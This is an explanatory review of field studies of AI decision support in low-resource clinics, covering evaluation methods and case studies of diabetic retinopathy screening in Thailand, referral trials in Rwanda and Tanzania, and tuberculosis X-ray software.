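# Field studies of AI diagnostic support in low-resource clinics: designs, outcomes and failures

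## What field studies of AI decision support measure

Decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Clinics that lack doctors, laboratories and specialists have begun to try AI versions, which read medical images or comment on a clinician's notes. A nurse or other health worker still makes the decision and is responsible for it, an arrangement researchers call a human in the loop. In a field study, researchers give the tool to these staff during ordinary work and record what happens. Such studies have been run in Thailand, Malawi, China, Tanzania, Kenya and Nigeria, among other countries. Researchers examine whether diagnosis improves, whether patients end up healthier, how the tool affects the working day, and whether staff can tell its good advice from its bad. A tool may do well on some of these measures and not others, since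 staff may not use an accurate tool or may like one that doesn't help their patients.

### Inside a low-resource clinic

Many of these clinics have one clinician or none. *Human resource challenges in health systems* (Sheffel, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) analysed national surveys from ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The average health centre or health post had 2.8 clinical staff (doctors, clinical officers, nurses and midwives). About half of these facilities had one or none, with the share ranging from 22% in Tanzania to 88% in Nigeria. When surveyors returned unannounced, 35% of the health workers due on shift were absent.

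Clinical officers, who give most primary care in Kenya, are mid-level clinicians with about three years of training plus an internship. Nigerian community health extension workers (CHEWs) hold a three-year diploma and are often the only providers in rural clinics. Rwanda's community health workers have far less formal training and handle a limited list of common conditions.

Job titles are a weak guide to skill. In *The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa*, Daniels, Yi Chang and colleagues (2024) tested 16,127 providers in 11 countries with vignettes, which are scripted patient cases. The average provider diagnosed 60% of the cases correctly and managed 35% correctly. A third of the nurses did better than the average doctor in their own country. Real care is probably worse than these figures suggest, because vignettes measure what providers can do at their best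 rather than what they do when tired or busy.

Tests are also scarce. *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries* (Yadav, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from 2004 to 2018 to check which essential tests facilities offered. The median test was available in 19% of basic primary care facilities, 49% of better-staffed ones and 68% of hospitals. Malaria tests were available in 77% of primary care facilities and ultrasound in 1%. Some of these surveys are old, and availability rose in all four countries with repeat surveys. But facilities that stock a test can't always run it. *The "ready-to-hand" test*, a study of 40 community health centres in Sierra Leone in 2019, found only nine with both a laboratory space and a permanent technician. Where tests are missing, staff make their best guess from the symptoms and treat for that.

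In low-resource clinics, the nearest specialist may be hours away. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinical officers often face hard cases with no senior colleague to ask. In Amathole, a poor rural district of South Africa, nurses run the small clinics and a doctor may visit. *Core functions of primary care in Amathole District, South Africa* counts 144 such clinics, some reachable only by four-wheel-drive vehicle, and five larger centres of the kind that has a doctor and a radiographer. A patient referred from one of the small clinics may spend a day travelling and lose that day's wages, and some patients will not go.

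### Image readers, rule-based tools and LLM advisers

An image reader analyses a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score or a label. Its model is trained on many images that experts have labelled. The developer or the health programme usually chooses the score above which the software raises an alarm. The nurse often cannot read the image herself, so she decides what to do after seeing the result. She can refer the patient, order a confirming test, take the image again, or overrule the result because it does not fit what she sees in the patient.

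A rule-based tool follows a fixed decision tree that people wrote, usually from national guidelines, instead of using a learned model. The health worker enters a finding, the software asks the next question, and the sequence ends with a classification and a treatment. Rwanda has put its national guideline for community health workers into a phone app that works this way. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues report in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025) that 1,500 workers had the app by December 2024. They warn that its closed-ended tree may miss unusual cases and conditions outside its scope. The worker's judgement affects what she observes and enters, and whether she follows the advice. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited effect of earlier rule-based tools to rigid logic, heavy data entry and poor fit with clinic routine. Still, anyone can inspect the rules,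 and the same findings always produce the same advice.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text. It can read clinical notes and reply in ordinary language. When used as an adviser, it comments on what the clinician has written, and the clinician keeps or changes the plan. It can handle cases that no decision tree covers, but it can also give wrong advice in fluent prose. Most of its training text comes from richer health systems with different diseases and better-stocked laboratories. It also depends on what is in the notes, so if nobody counted a child's breaths, it has to work without that number.

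### Questions without patients

Testing a model on questions costs much less than testing it in a clinic. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) used more realistic questions than those in a medical exam. They asked 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients over three weeks. Local nurses screened 7,143 recordings and kept 5,609. General practitioners and senior nurses then answered most of these, and five LLMs answered the same questions.

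Six senior doctors scored answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 items, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information and possible harm. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve their disagreements, leaving 506. The two best models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and all five models scored above the local clinicians. Prompting in Kinyarwanda instead of English lowered scores by only 0.15 points, although one model produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. An LLM answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's answer. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the gap has more likely grown than shrunk.

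This is good evidence that LLMs can write sound answers to the questions health workers have. However, none of the answers was used to treat a patient, and the test conditions were easier than those in a clinic in several ways. The researchers had trained the workers to describe a case completely, and the nurses discarded recordings that lacked the information needed for a sound answer. The scorers seemed to prefer long, structured replies. The clinicians' short replies scored well on leaving out irrelevant material but poorly on completeness, and it is not obvious which of the two matters more to a worker treating a sick child. The doctors judged harm by imagining that someone followed the answer. Rutunda and colleagues point out that real consultations involve more than a single question and answer, and that health workers might not act on the advice.

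Shadow mode is one step closer to the clinic. Researchers run the AI on real cases and log its output without showing it to the clinician. Menon and colleagues planned a shadow-mode study as the Rwandan follow-up. Community health workers would record 800 consultations, an LLM would make a referral decision from each transcript, and panels of doctors would judge both the LLM's decisions and the health workers' own. This design tests the model on real conversations, gaps included, without exposing patients to its mistakes. But because health workers never see the advice, researchers can't learn whether they would misunderstand it, ignore it or follow it when it is wrong, which is what field studies are meant to find out.

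### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Researchers measure a tool's accuracy against a reference standard, the judgement or test result that the study treats as the right answer. Sensitivity is the share of sick people the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. When the tool flags a patient, a nurse needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the patient is sick. It depends heavily on how common the disease is.

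Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people of whom 2% have the disease. Of the 20 sick people the tool flags 18 and misses two. Of the 980 healthy people it clears 882 and flags 98. The nurse therefore sees 116 alarms, and 18 of them are right:

Positive predictive value = 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared person is healthy, is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%. In a hospital ward where 20% of patients have the disease, the same software raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. A nurse in the village clinic who learns to ignore alarms is responding sensibly to the odds, but she will eventually ignore one of the 18 true ones.

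Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases, so a programme has to decide how many wasted journeys it will accept for each case it finds. In field studies where confirmatory tests are scarce, researchers may test only the flagged patients. They can then count false alarms but not missed cases, so they can report the predictive value of an alarm but not the sensitivity.

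### From accuracy to patient outcome

Suppose the village clinic starts using the tool. The nurse sees 16 of the 18 true alarms, because the connection fails twice. She refers 12 of those patients, eight make the journey, and treatment changes the course of the disease for five. These figures are invented, but losses of each kind are common. Although the tool has a sensitivity of 90%, only a quarter of the sick patients benefit. If the nurse would have caught two of those five unaided, the tool helped only three. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) therefore sets the standard that a clinician with AI should do better than the same clinician without it. The 98 false alarms go through the same steps and lead to needless trips and treatment.

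AI advice improves a patient's health through a series of steps: the advice is accurate, the clinician sees it, she follows it, care changes, and the patient does better. Most studies measure one or two of these steps and infer the rest. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) set out two conditions for inferring better health from changed care. The new test must be more accurate than existing practice, and the particular changes in care that it causes must benefit patients. Neither condition can be assumed. *Defining the clinical pathway in Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the extreme case of a 99% accurate test for a disease with no effective treatment. A poor clinic that has run out of the necessary drug is in the same position.

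Changes in care are also easy to measure badly. In a before-and-after design, the clinician writes a plan, sees the test result and revises the plan. This design is cheap, and each patient serves as their own control. But Staub and colleagues point out that clinicians who know they can revise may take less care over the first plan, which makes the test look more useful than it is. A randomised trial that records the care patients actually received avoids this problem.

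A test occasionally helps patients without changing their treatment, and a study that looks only at treatment would miss that benefit. Staub and colleagues cite research on back pain in which scans left treatment plans unchanged but patients reported slightly better outcomes, apparently because the scan reassured them.

### Advice followed and advice ignored

Separate measures cover the middle of the chain, where a person follows or rejects the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on this step. The basic scheme sorts decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

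| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance, which many researchers call automation bias, is following wrong advice from a machine. Its rate is the number of times people followed wrong advice divided by the number of times they received it. Under-reliance is ignoring correct advice, and its rate is the number of times people ignored correct advice divided by the number of times they received it.

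The rate at which people follow wrong AI advice depends on the denominator. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they followed wrong advice in 15.3% (25% minus 9.7%). They therefore followed the AI in 61% of the trials in which it was wrong, and overrode it in 28% of the trials in which it was right. Adding explanations and more detailed advice made participants follow the AI more often. This increased the total number of correct decisions because the AI was usually right, but it did not make participants better at spotting errors. If the experiment had measured only agreement with the AI, this change would have looked like a success.

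Agreement can also mislead because a clinician who already suspected malaria will agree with software that suggests it, even if the advice had no influence on her. To measure that influence, researchers need to record her decision both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. However, 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so they offer little guidance on how a nurse responds to advice late in her shift. A field study must also determine whether each piece of advice was right, which is difficult when confirming tests are scarce.

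*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study with India's village health workers, the ASHAs, argues that over-reliance is usually worse than rejecting correct advice. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training and her supervisors, and the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. This argument is persuasive where ordinary care is decent. Where providers manage only about a third of standard cases correctly, as Daniels and colleagues found, falling back on ordinary care is itself dangerous, and ignoring good advice does more harm than the argument allows.

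### Time, uptake, surveys and observation

Whether staff keep using a tool depends on more than its accuracy. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), a study of Kenyan clinicians using an LLM tool, lists trust, ease of use, fit with the workflow, training and a supportive workplace among the conditions for continued use.

Time is the easiest of these to measure, with a stopwatch or the software's log. However, average consultation length can stay the same while staff spend less time talking and more time typing, and it excludes time spent queuing and the day a patient loses to a false referral. Logs also record uptake, meaning how often staff open the advice and how often they change a plan afterwards, but not whether the change was an improvement. In the Nigerian study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), health workers liked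 the advice and changed prescriptions for more than half of their patients, but doctors on site saw little or no improvement.

Surveys of trust and satisfaction are popular because they are cheap to run, but they measure attitudes, which are only loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Raees and Papangelis add that people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

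Observing staff at work shows what logs don't record, such as a nurse entering all her patients' details at the end of the day, after the decisions have been made. Observation is slow, so it usually covers few clinics, and people behave differently when a researcher is watching.

### Clustering and the design effect

A trial could randomly assign each patient to care with or without the AI. But a clinician who reads good advice about one child's pneumonia will remember it for the next child, so the comparison group is partly exposed to the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians for this reason. A trial that randomly assigns whole groups to an arm, such as all patients of one clinician, is called a cluster-randomised trial. The number of patients in such a trial overstates how much information it provides.

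Patients in a cluster resemble one another. They share a clinician with fixed habits, and often a neighbourhood and its diseases, so the fiftieth patient adds less information than the first. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses the resemblance. Pagel, Prost and colleagues (2011), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes*, define it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. At 0, patients of the same clinician are no more alike than patients of different ones, and at 1 they all have the same outcome. With *m* patients per cluster, the trial must be larger than an individually randomised one by the

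Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 20 clinicians, 50 patients each and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 505 independent ones. Adding clinicians would help far more than adding patients. With ten times as many patients from the same clinicians, the design effect rises to 10.98, and the 10,000 patients are equivalent to only about 911 independent ones. However many patients the trial recruits, 20 clinicians cannot provide more than the equivalent of 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 independent patients.

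An ICC of 0.02 is realistic. Stuart, Becque and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, calculated 55 ICCs from 17 primary care trials and found a median of 0.016 and a maximum of 0.186. ICCs also vary by outcome. In trials from India, Bangladesh and Malawi, Pagel and colleagues found lower values for deaths than for measures of care, such as attendance at antenatal visits. Prescribing may well cluster more than recovery does, because it follows a clinician's habits. When analysts ignore clustering in a cluster-randomised trial, their margins of error are too narrow, and they can mistake a difference between a few good clinicians and a few poor ones for an effect of the software.

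## Thailand: retinal screening by nurses

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and in the late, proliferative stage the eye grows fragile new ones that bleed easily. In diabetic macular oedema, fluid collects in the centre of the retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but patients often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes.

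Someone then has to read the photographs, and Thailand has 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 report in MIT Technology Review. The health ministry aims to screen 60% of these patients every year, which is 2.7 million people, or 13,500 per specialist. Google had built software that reads retinal photographs, and first tried it in working clinics in Thailand.

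### The wait for a reading

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They first examined the routine that the software was meant to replace, in which a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and made an initial assessment. Most nurses felt able to tell whether disease was present, but they could not grade it. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. An ophthalmologist or retinal specialist, who was usually elsewhere, therefore decided whether to refer the patient.

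Nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks of patients and got replies one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had a reply within days. MIT Technology Review reports that the longest wait was 10 weeks. If a nurse missed a patient's disease, the photograph went into the emailed batch, so the patients who most needed a second reading could wait the longest.

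The nurses hoped to improve their own readings by learning from the software's. Several also hoped that matching results from the software would help convince doctors, who tended to dismiss the nurses' assessments ("They don't believe us," one nurse said).

### What the software did with a photograph

The nurse photographed the patient's retina and uploaded the image to a remote server. The model checked the image for signs of disease, such as blocked or leaking vessels, and returned a result with a recommendation on whether to refer the patient. In principle this took less than 10 minutes. Google's team put the model's accuracy at more than 90%, which it called "human specialist level".

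If a photograph's quality fell below a set threshold, the software labelled it ungradable and returned no reading. The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set the threshold to keep its readings accurate. The caution also has a medical reason because, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, a blur or a dark area may hide the part of the retina where the disease is. An all-clear based on the visible part could be false. Under the study's first protocol, a patient with an ungradable image automatically got a referral to an ophthalmologist.

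### Eleven clinics over eight months

For eight months, Beede's team regularly visited the clinics, which were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses before and after the software arrived. This kind of study can show why a tool produces fewer answers in a clinic than in a laboratory, but it can't measure accuracy or patient outcomes.

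The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a later review, reports that the rejection rate in the Thai programme varied from 8% to 39%. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Lighting differed between clinics, and a room that is too bright shrinks the pupil, which darkens the photograph.

The cameras also varied. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which used photographs taken in the national programme in 2015 and 2017, lists seven models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. All were non-mydriatic, meaning designed to work without drops to widen the pupil. Drops can still make many more images gradable. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of 700 people with diabetes that used a hand-held camera, at least one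 eye was ungradable in 31.0% of patients before drops and 11.4% after. Both eyes were ungradable in 12.0% before drops and 1.1% after. Doctors graded these images, so poor image quality limits human readers as well as AI. But drops take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours afterwards, which is a real drawback in a crowded clinic and for anyone who has to travel home alone.

When the software rejected a photograph, some nurses spent time retaking or editing it in the hope that it would be accepted. The protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist, even if the nurse was right that the eye was healthy. Nurses were most frustrated when they could see no disease in the image and thought the referral unnecessary. Google's team later considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases.

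Slow internet connections also caused delays, because each photograph had to reach the server before anyone had a result. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that patients had been queuing since 6 a.m. and staff had screened only 10 of them in two hours. A poor connection now held up the whole queue, whereas under the old routine it had delayed only the nurse's email, after the patient had gone home. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection problems also forced some clinics to reschedule appointments.

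Nurses presented the study to patients, who had to consent before taking part. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining because an on-the-spot referral could mean a long journey, lost time and extra expense. This was a reasonable way to look after patients, but it may have skewed the sample. If the patients with the hardest journeys stayed out, those who joined were probably better able to act on a referral than the average patient in these clinics.

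When the system worked, it was much faster than the old routine, and nurses could identify a patient with disease and arrange a referral at once. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients cared little whether a person or a machine read their photographs and much more about how the visit went.

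### What a quality threshold does to patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 of them have sight-threatening disease. The study's rejection rate of a little over a fifth is per image, and each patient has two eyes. If each image independently had a 20% chance of rejection, 36% of patients would have at least one rejected. If bad light or a cataract spoils both images together, the share is closer to 20%. At the lower figure, and assuming disease doesn't affect image quality, 200 patients get no reading, of whom 20 have the disease and 180 do not.

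Automatic referral sends all 200 to a specialist. None of the 20 gets a false all-clear, but nine in ten journeys are unnecessary.

The alternative is to lower the threshold and let the model read the poor images, on which it would make more mistakes. Suppose it flagged 70% of the sick patients and cleared 85% of the healthy ones (invented figures, well below its performance on good images). It would then refer 14 sick patients and 27 healthy ones. Only 41 people would have to travel, but six sick patients would be told they had no disease and go home untreated.

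The better choice depends on how many patients make the journey. If half of them do, automatic referral brings 10 of the 20 sick patients to a specialist and reading the poor images brings seven, but automatic referral also tells 153 more healthy people to travel. Patients who hear only that the photograph was bad have less reason to go than those who hear that it shows disease. If fewer than 35% of the patients with rejected images attended, automatic referral would bring in fewer than seven of the sick patients and would still tell more healthy people to travel.

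Beede reports that Google's team chose a third option during the study, amending the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared patients needless travel, lost work and worry. It also returned these patients to something like the old routine, in which they waited for a distant specialist to read the photograph. In the example, this applies to 200 of the 1,000 patients, so the software saves the specialists at most four-fifths of the reading.

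### The accuracy study

Beede's team worked alongside a larger study of the software's accuracy in reading photographs in the same national programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) describes that study, which recruited adults on the national diabetes registry who were due for screening at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The researchers excluded people already diagnosed with advanced retinopathy or macular oedema, those who had had retinal laser treatment or surgery, and those whose eyes could not be photographed at all. The analysis included 7,651 of the 7,940 patients considered.

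Each patient got the software's result and referral advice during the visit. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image. The researchers compared the two sets of readings by measuring both against a reference standard from a separate panel. Yuan and Lee (2022) describe this panel as three retina specialists certified in the United States in their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. The main target was vision-threatening retinopathy, meaning severe non-proliferative disease (the last stage before new vessels grow), proliferative disease or macular oedema.

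| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software missed fewer cases than the retina specialists did, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). The result is strong because the photographs came from ordinary primary care sites and retina specialists are a demanding comparison.

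The study still leaves the effect on ordinary care uncertain. Yuan and Lee point out that the graders in Thailand's national programme are not retina specialists, so the study did not compare the software with the graders it would usually be used alongside. They call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance at referral and less work for human graders. Every patient in the study had the software's reading, so there was no comparison group to show whether it led more people to treatment. Earlier detection also does not help patients if the hospital has no room to treat them.

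Of the 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred to a specialist for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The predictive value of 79.2% applies only to the software's positive results for vision-threatening disease, not to all referrals.

### Ungradable images and reported accuracy

The two Thai studies can both be right because they measured different things. The accuracy study measured whether the software's readings were correct, while Beede's team looked at how often nurses got a usable result and the consequences when they didn't. A system can read good photographs as well as a specialist but give no result for a fifth of all the photographs taken.

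How researchers count those unread photographs can greatly change the reported accuracy. In the example of 1,000 patients, the software reads the photographs of 800, of whom 80 are sick. At the sensitivity and specificity Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found, it flags 73 of the 80 and clears 687 of the 720 healthy patients. Researchers could count the other 200 patients in three ways.

| Treatment of the 200 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
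|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 73/80 = 91% | 687/720 = 95% |
| Counted as flagged | 93/100 = 93% | 687/900 = 76% |
| Counted as not flagged | 73/100 = 73% | 867/900 = 96% |

All three rows use the same software and differ only in how they count ungradable patients. Leaving these patients out makes the software look best. Counting them as flagged most closely matches a programme that refers them all, and includes the false alarms those referrals create. The last row describes a clinic that sends them home and never follows them up.

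Many published studies exclude ungradable images from their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a scoping review of AI screening in low- and middle-income countries in which about 31 studies had done so. An earlier test of Google's model on images from the Thai programme, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues' *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), also used only gradable images. This is a fair way to compare two readers of the same photographs, but the results are a poor guide to how many sick patients a clinic will find.

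Real data show the same effect. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) describes a test of four commercial systems on 2,068 photographs from 689 people in a screening programme in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania. Trained graders from the English screening programme supplied the reference standard. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy (disease serious enough for a specialist visit) ranged from 83.9% to 93.7% with all the photographs included, and from 91.2% to 96.6% without those the graders had judged ungradable. Excluding these photographs therefore reduced the share of cases missed by the lowest-scoring system from 16% to less than 9%.

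The increase also means that the systems missed disease more often in patients with poor photographs than in other patients. The example above assumed that poor photographs occur at random, but they may be more common in older patients or those with cataracts. The patients a study excludes can therefore differ from those it includes.

In the same test, specificity ranged from 70.3% for the most sensitive system to 79.0% for the least sensitive. Three of the four systems found all 93 cases of proliferative disease, and the fourth missed one. For clinics with internet connections like those in Thailand, the ability to work offline may matter as much as these differences in accuracy. One system worked offline as standard, a second could be supplied that way, and the makers of the other two said only that they might be able to offer it. Several developers declined to take part or did not reply,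 so the four systems tested may not be typical of the market.

### Immediate results and attendance at referral

A patient who learns the result during the visit can talk to the nurse and plan the trip to the specialist before leaving. Under the old Thai routine, the clinic had to find the patient again weeks later. Neither Thai study tested whether quick results bring more people to the specialist, though it seems obvious that they should.

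Mathenge and colleagues published RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda, in 2022. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) rate its risk of bias as low in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. The researchers randomised 275 patients whom AI software had identified from their photographs as needing a referral. Of these, 136 got the result immediately, with a colour-coded report. The other 139 got it three to five days later, by text message and phone call, after a human had graded their images.

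Within 30 days, 51.5% of the first group had attended the specialist clinic, compared with 39.6% of the second. That is one extra visit for about every eight patients referred. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 2.61, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to a large one.

The design isolates the effect of timing, since the software chose the patients in both arms. A human grader who could read the photographs on the spot might achieve the same increase. The case for AI is that such a grader is seldom available, as the figures for Thailand show. RAIDERS also left out patients with ungradable images, who caused the most trouble in Thailand. Almost half the patients who got an immediate result still did not go to their referral appointment.

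A larger trial in Tanzania randomised 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to one of two screening services. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports the results, published in 2026. Half the participants had AI screening with an immediate result and in-person counselling. The other half had standard screening, in which a health worker at a hospital read the images and someone phoned the patient with the result and advice. The trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, gives the usual wait for that call as two to four weeks.

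Among patients with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. This gain was larger than in Rwanda, where AI removed a shorter delay. But the AI group received advice in a conversation with a health worker, while the standard group received it by phone. The conversation may have been more persuasive, and the trial cannot separate that effect from the effect of speed. Patients who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group. The 26-day difference is about as long as the standard group waited for the phone call, so the two groups seem to have taken a similar time to act once they knew their results.

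Leigh and colleagues pooled six earlier studies from Rwanda, Thailand, China and the United States. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend follow-up after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements. The authors consider the evidence low-certainty because the size of the gain varied widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The gain is also hard to attribute to the AI alone, since several of the programmes added reminders, scheduling calls or patient education at the same time. Gains were largest where few patients had attended before. In two of the American studies, the comparison group received no screening result, only a routine instruction to see an eye doctor, so those studies provide little evidence on the effect of replacing a human reader with software.

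### Thai public hospitals since the first studies

Google has since worked on implementation and cost-effectiveness with the Thai government department that runs the national screening programme. Google plans for the company Perceptra to supply the model to public hospitals. Google Research says a diagnosis in its screening partnerships can take as little as two minutes.

*Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an online platform that the researchers built to carry photographs, readings and referrals at a single community hospital. For 32 weeks, Google's model and trained staff read the photographs in alternate weeks, and a retinal specialist checked the readings remotely. The researchers recorded no system failures or interruptions, a clear improvement on the slow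 uploads that Beede's team saw.

In the AI weeks the hospital screened 645 patients, and the software flagged 201 of them (31.2%), almost exactly the share that got a referral in the 2022 study. The specialist agreed with 129 of the 201 and judged the other 72 (36%) to be false alarms. Among the 444 patients whom the software cleared, the specialist found five who should have had a referral. Most of the software's errors were therefore unnecessary referrals. Of the 129 patients whose referral the specialist confirmed, 115 (89.1%) attended.

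In the manual weeks, staff flagged 175 of 730 patients. They referred 11 immediately and gave the other 164 an appointment with a visiting general ophthalmologist. Forty-eight of those 164 were never examined. The ophthalmologist examined the other 116 and referred 11, all for eye conditions other than retinopathy.

Leigh and colleagues give attendance in the manual weeks as 77.3% in one place and 70.9% in another. Both can be calculated from the hospital's numbers, using different groups of patients. Of the 22 patients who got an onward referral, 17 attended (77.3%). Of the 175 patients whom staff had flagged, 124 saw an eye doctor of some kind (70.9%). Neither figure is directly comparable with the 89.1% in the AI weeks, because that figure leaves out the false alarms and the platform also sent text reminders to patients whom the AI had flagged. The difference between 77.3% and 89.1% could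 easily be due to chance (p = 0.158).

The software's 129 referrals and the staff's 11 are also not counts of eye disease cases. Leigh and colleagues list ungradable images among this study's grounds for referral, so some of the 129 may have been referred because neither the software nor the specialist could read their photographs. They put the ungradable share at 58.3%. This can't be a share of all patients, since the software flagged only 31.2% of them, but it may be a share of the referrals or of the photographs before staff retook them. The hospital screened without pupil-widening drops from January to March and with them from April to August.

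## Malawi: chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a curable bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air. Clinics often miss it. A cough is a poor guide to who has TB because so many patients have one. In *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough*, MacPherson, Webb and colleagues (2021) note that the share of adults at primary clinics who report a possible TB symptom can approach 60%. Better tests look for the bacterium in sputum, the mucus a patient coughs up from the lungs. Microscopy misses many cases, and growing the bacterium in a laboratory is slow. Xpert, a cartridge-based molecular test, is more sensitive than microscopy, but it is expensive and each machine can process only a few samples at a time.

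A digital chest X-ray is quick and uses few supplies, so a clinic could X-ray everyone with a cough and keep Xpert tests for those whose X-rays suggest tuberculosis. Software can read the images if the clinic has no one who can.

### From X-ray to sputum test

A radiographer takes the X-ray, and a neural network looks for patterns that suggest TB. It returns a score from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some products. A higher score means the image looks more like TB, but the score is not a probability. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), a Ugandan screening study, found that only 24% of people who scored 0.9 or more out of 1 had a positive Xpert result.

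The programme chooses a cut-off score, and people who score above it give sputum for testing. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mobile screening team in Manila chose its cut-off for CAD4TB, one of the main commercial products. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 35% of 641 people for a sputum test. The team ran the same X-rays through the software and found that a cut-off of 27 would refer the same share. They started at 25 to miss fewer cases. But the laboratory could accept only 30 of these samples a day, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so they could refer at most 35%. In the first two weeks 37.5% scored above the cut-off, so the team raised it to 28.

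Eight months later, the team found that only 1.5% of samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, and raised the cut-off again, to 32. In the data collected by then, this cut-off would have avoided 402 of 2,218 tests and missed seven of 340 cases. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have avoided 1,579 tests and missed 88 cases, about a quarter. The true number of missed cases is probably higher for both cut-offs, because people who scored below 28 gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist referred them, and some of those who weren't tested may have had TB.

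The cut-off determines who gets a sputum test, but clinicians still have to decide what to do for patients with a cough who score low or test negative. In its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the World Health Organization (WHO) listed these products' inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback. Depending on the programme's rules, clinicians may also order a sputum test for someone with a low score or decide against one for someone with a high score.

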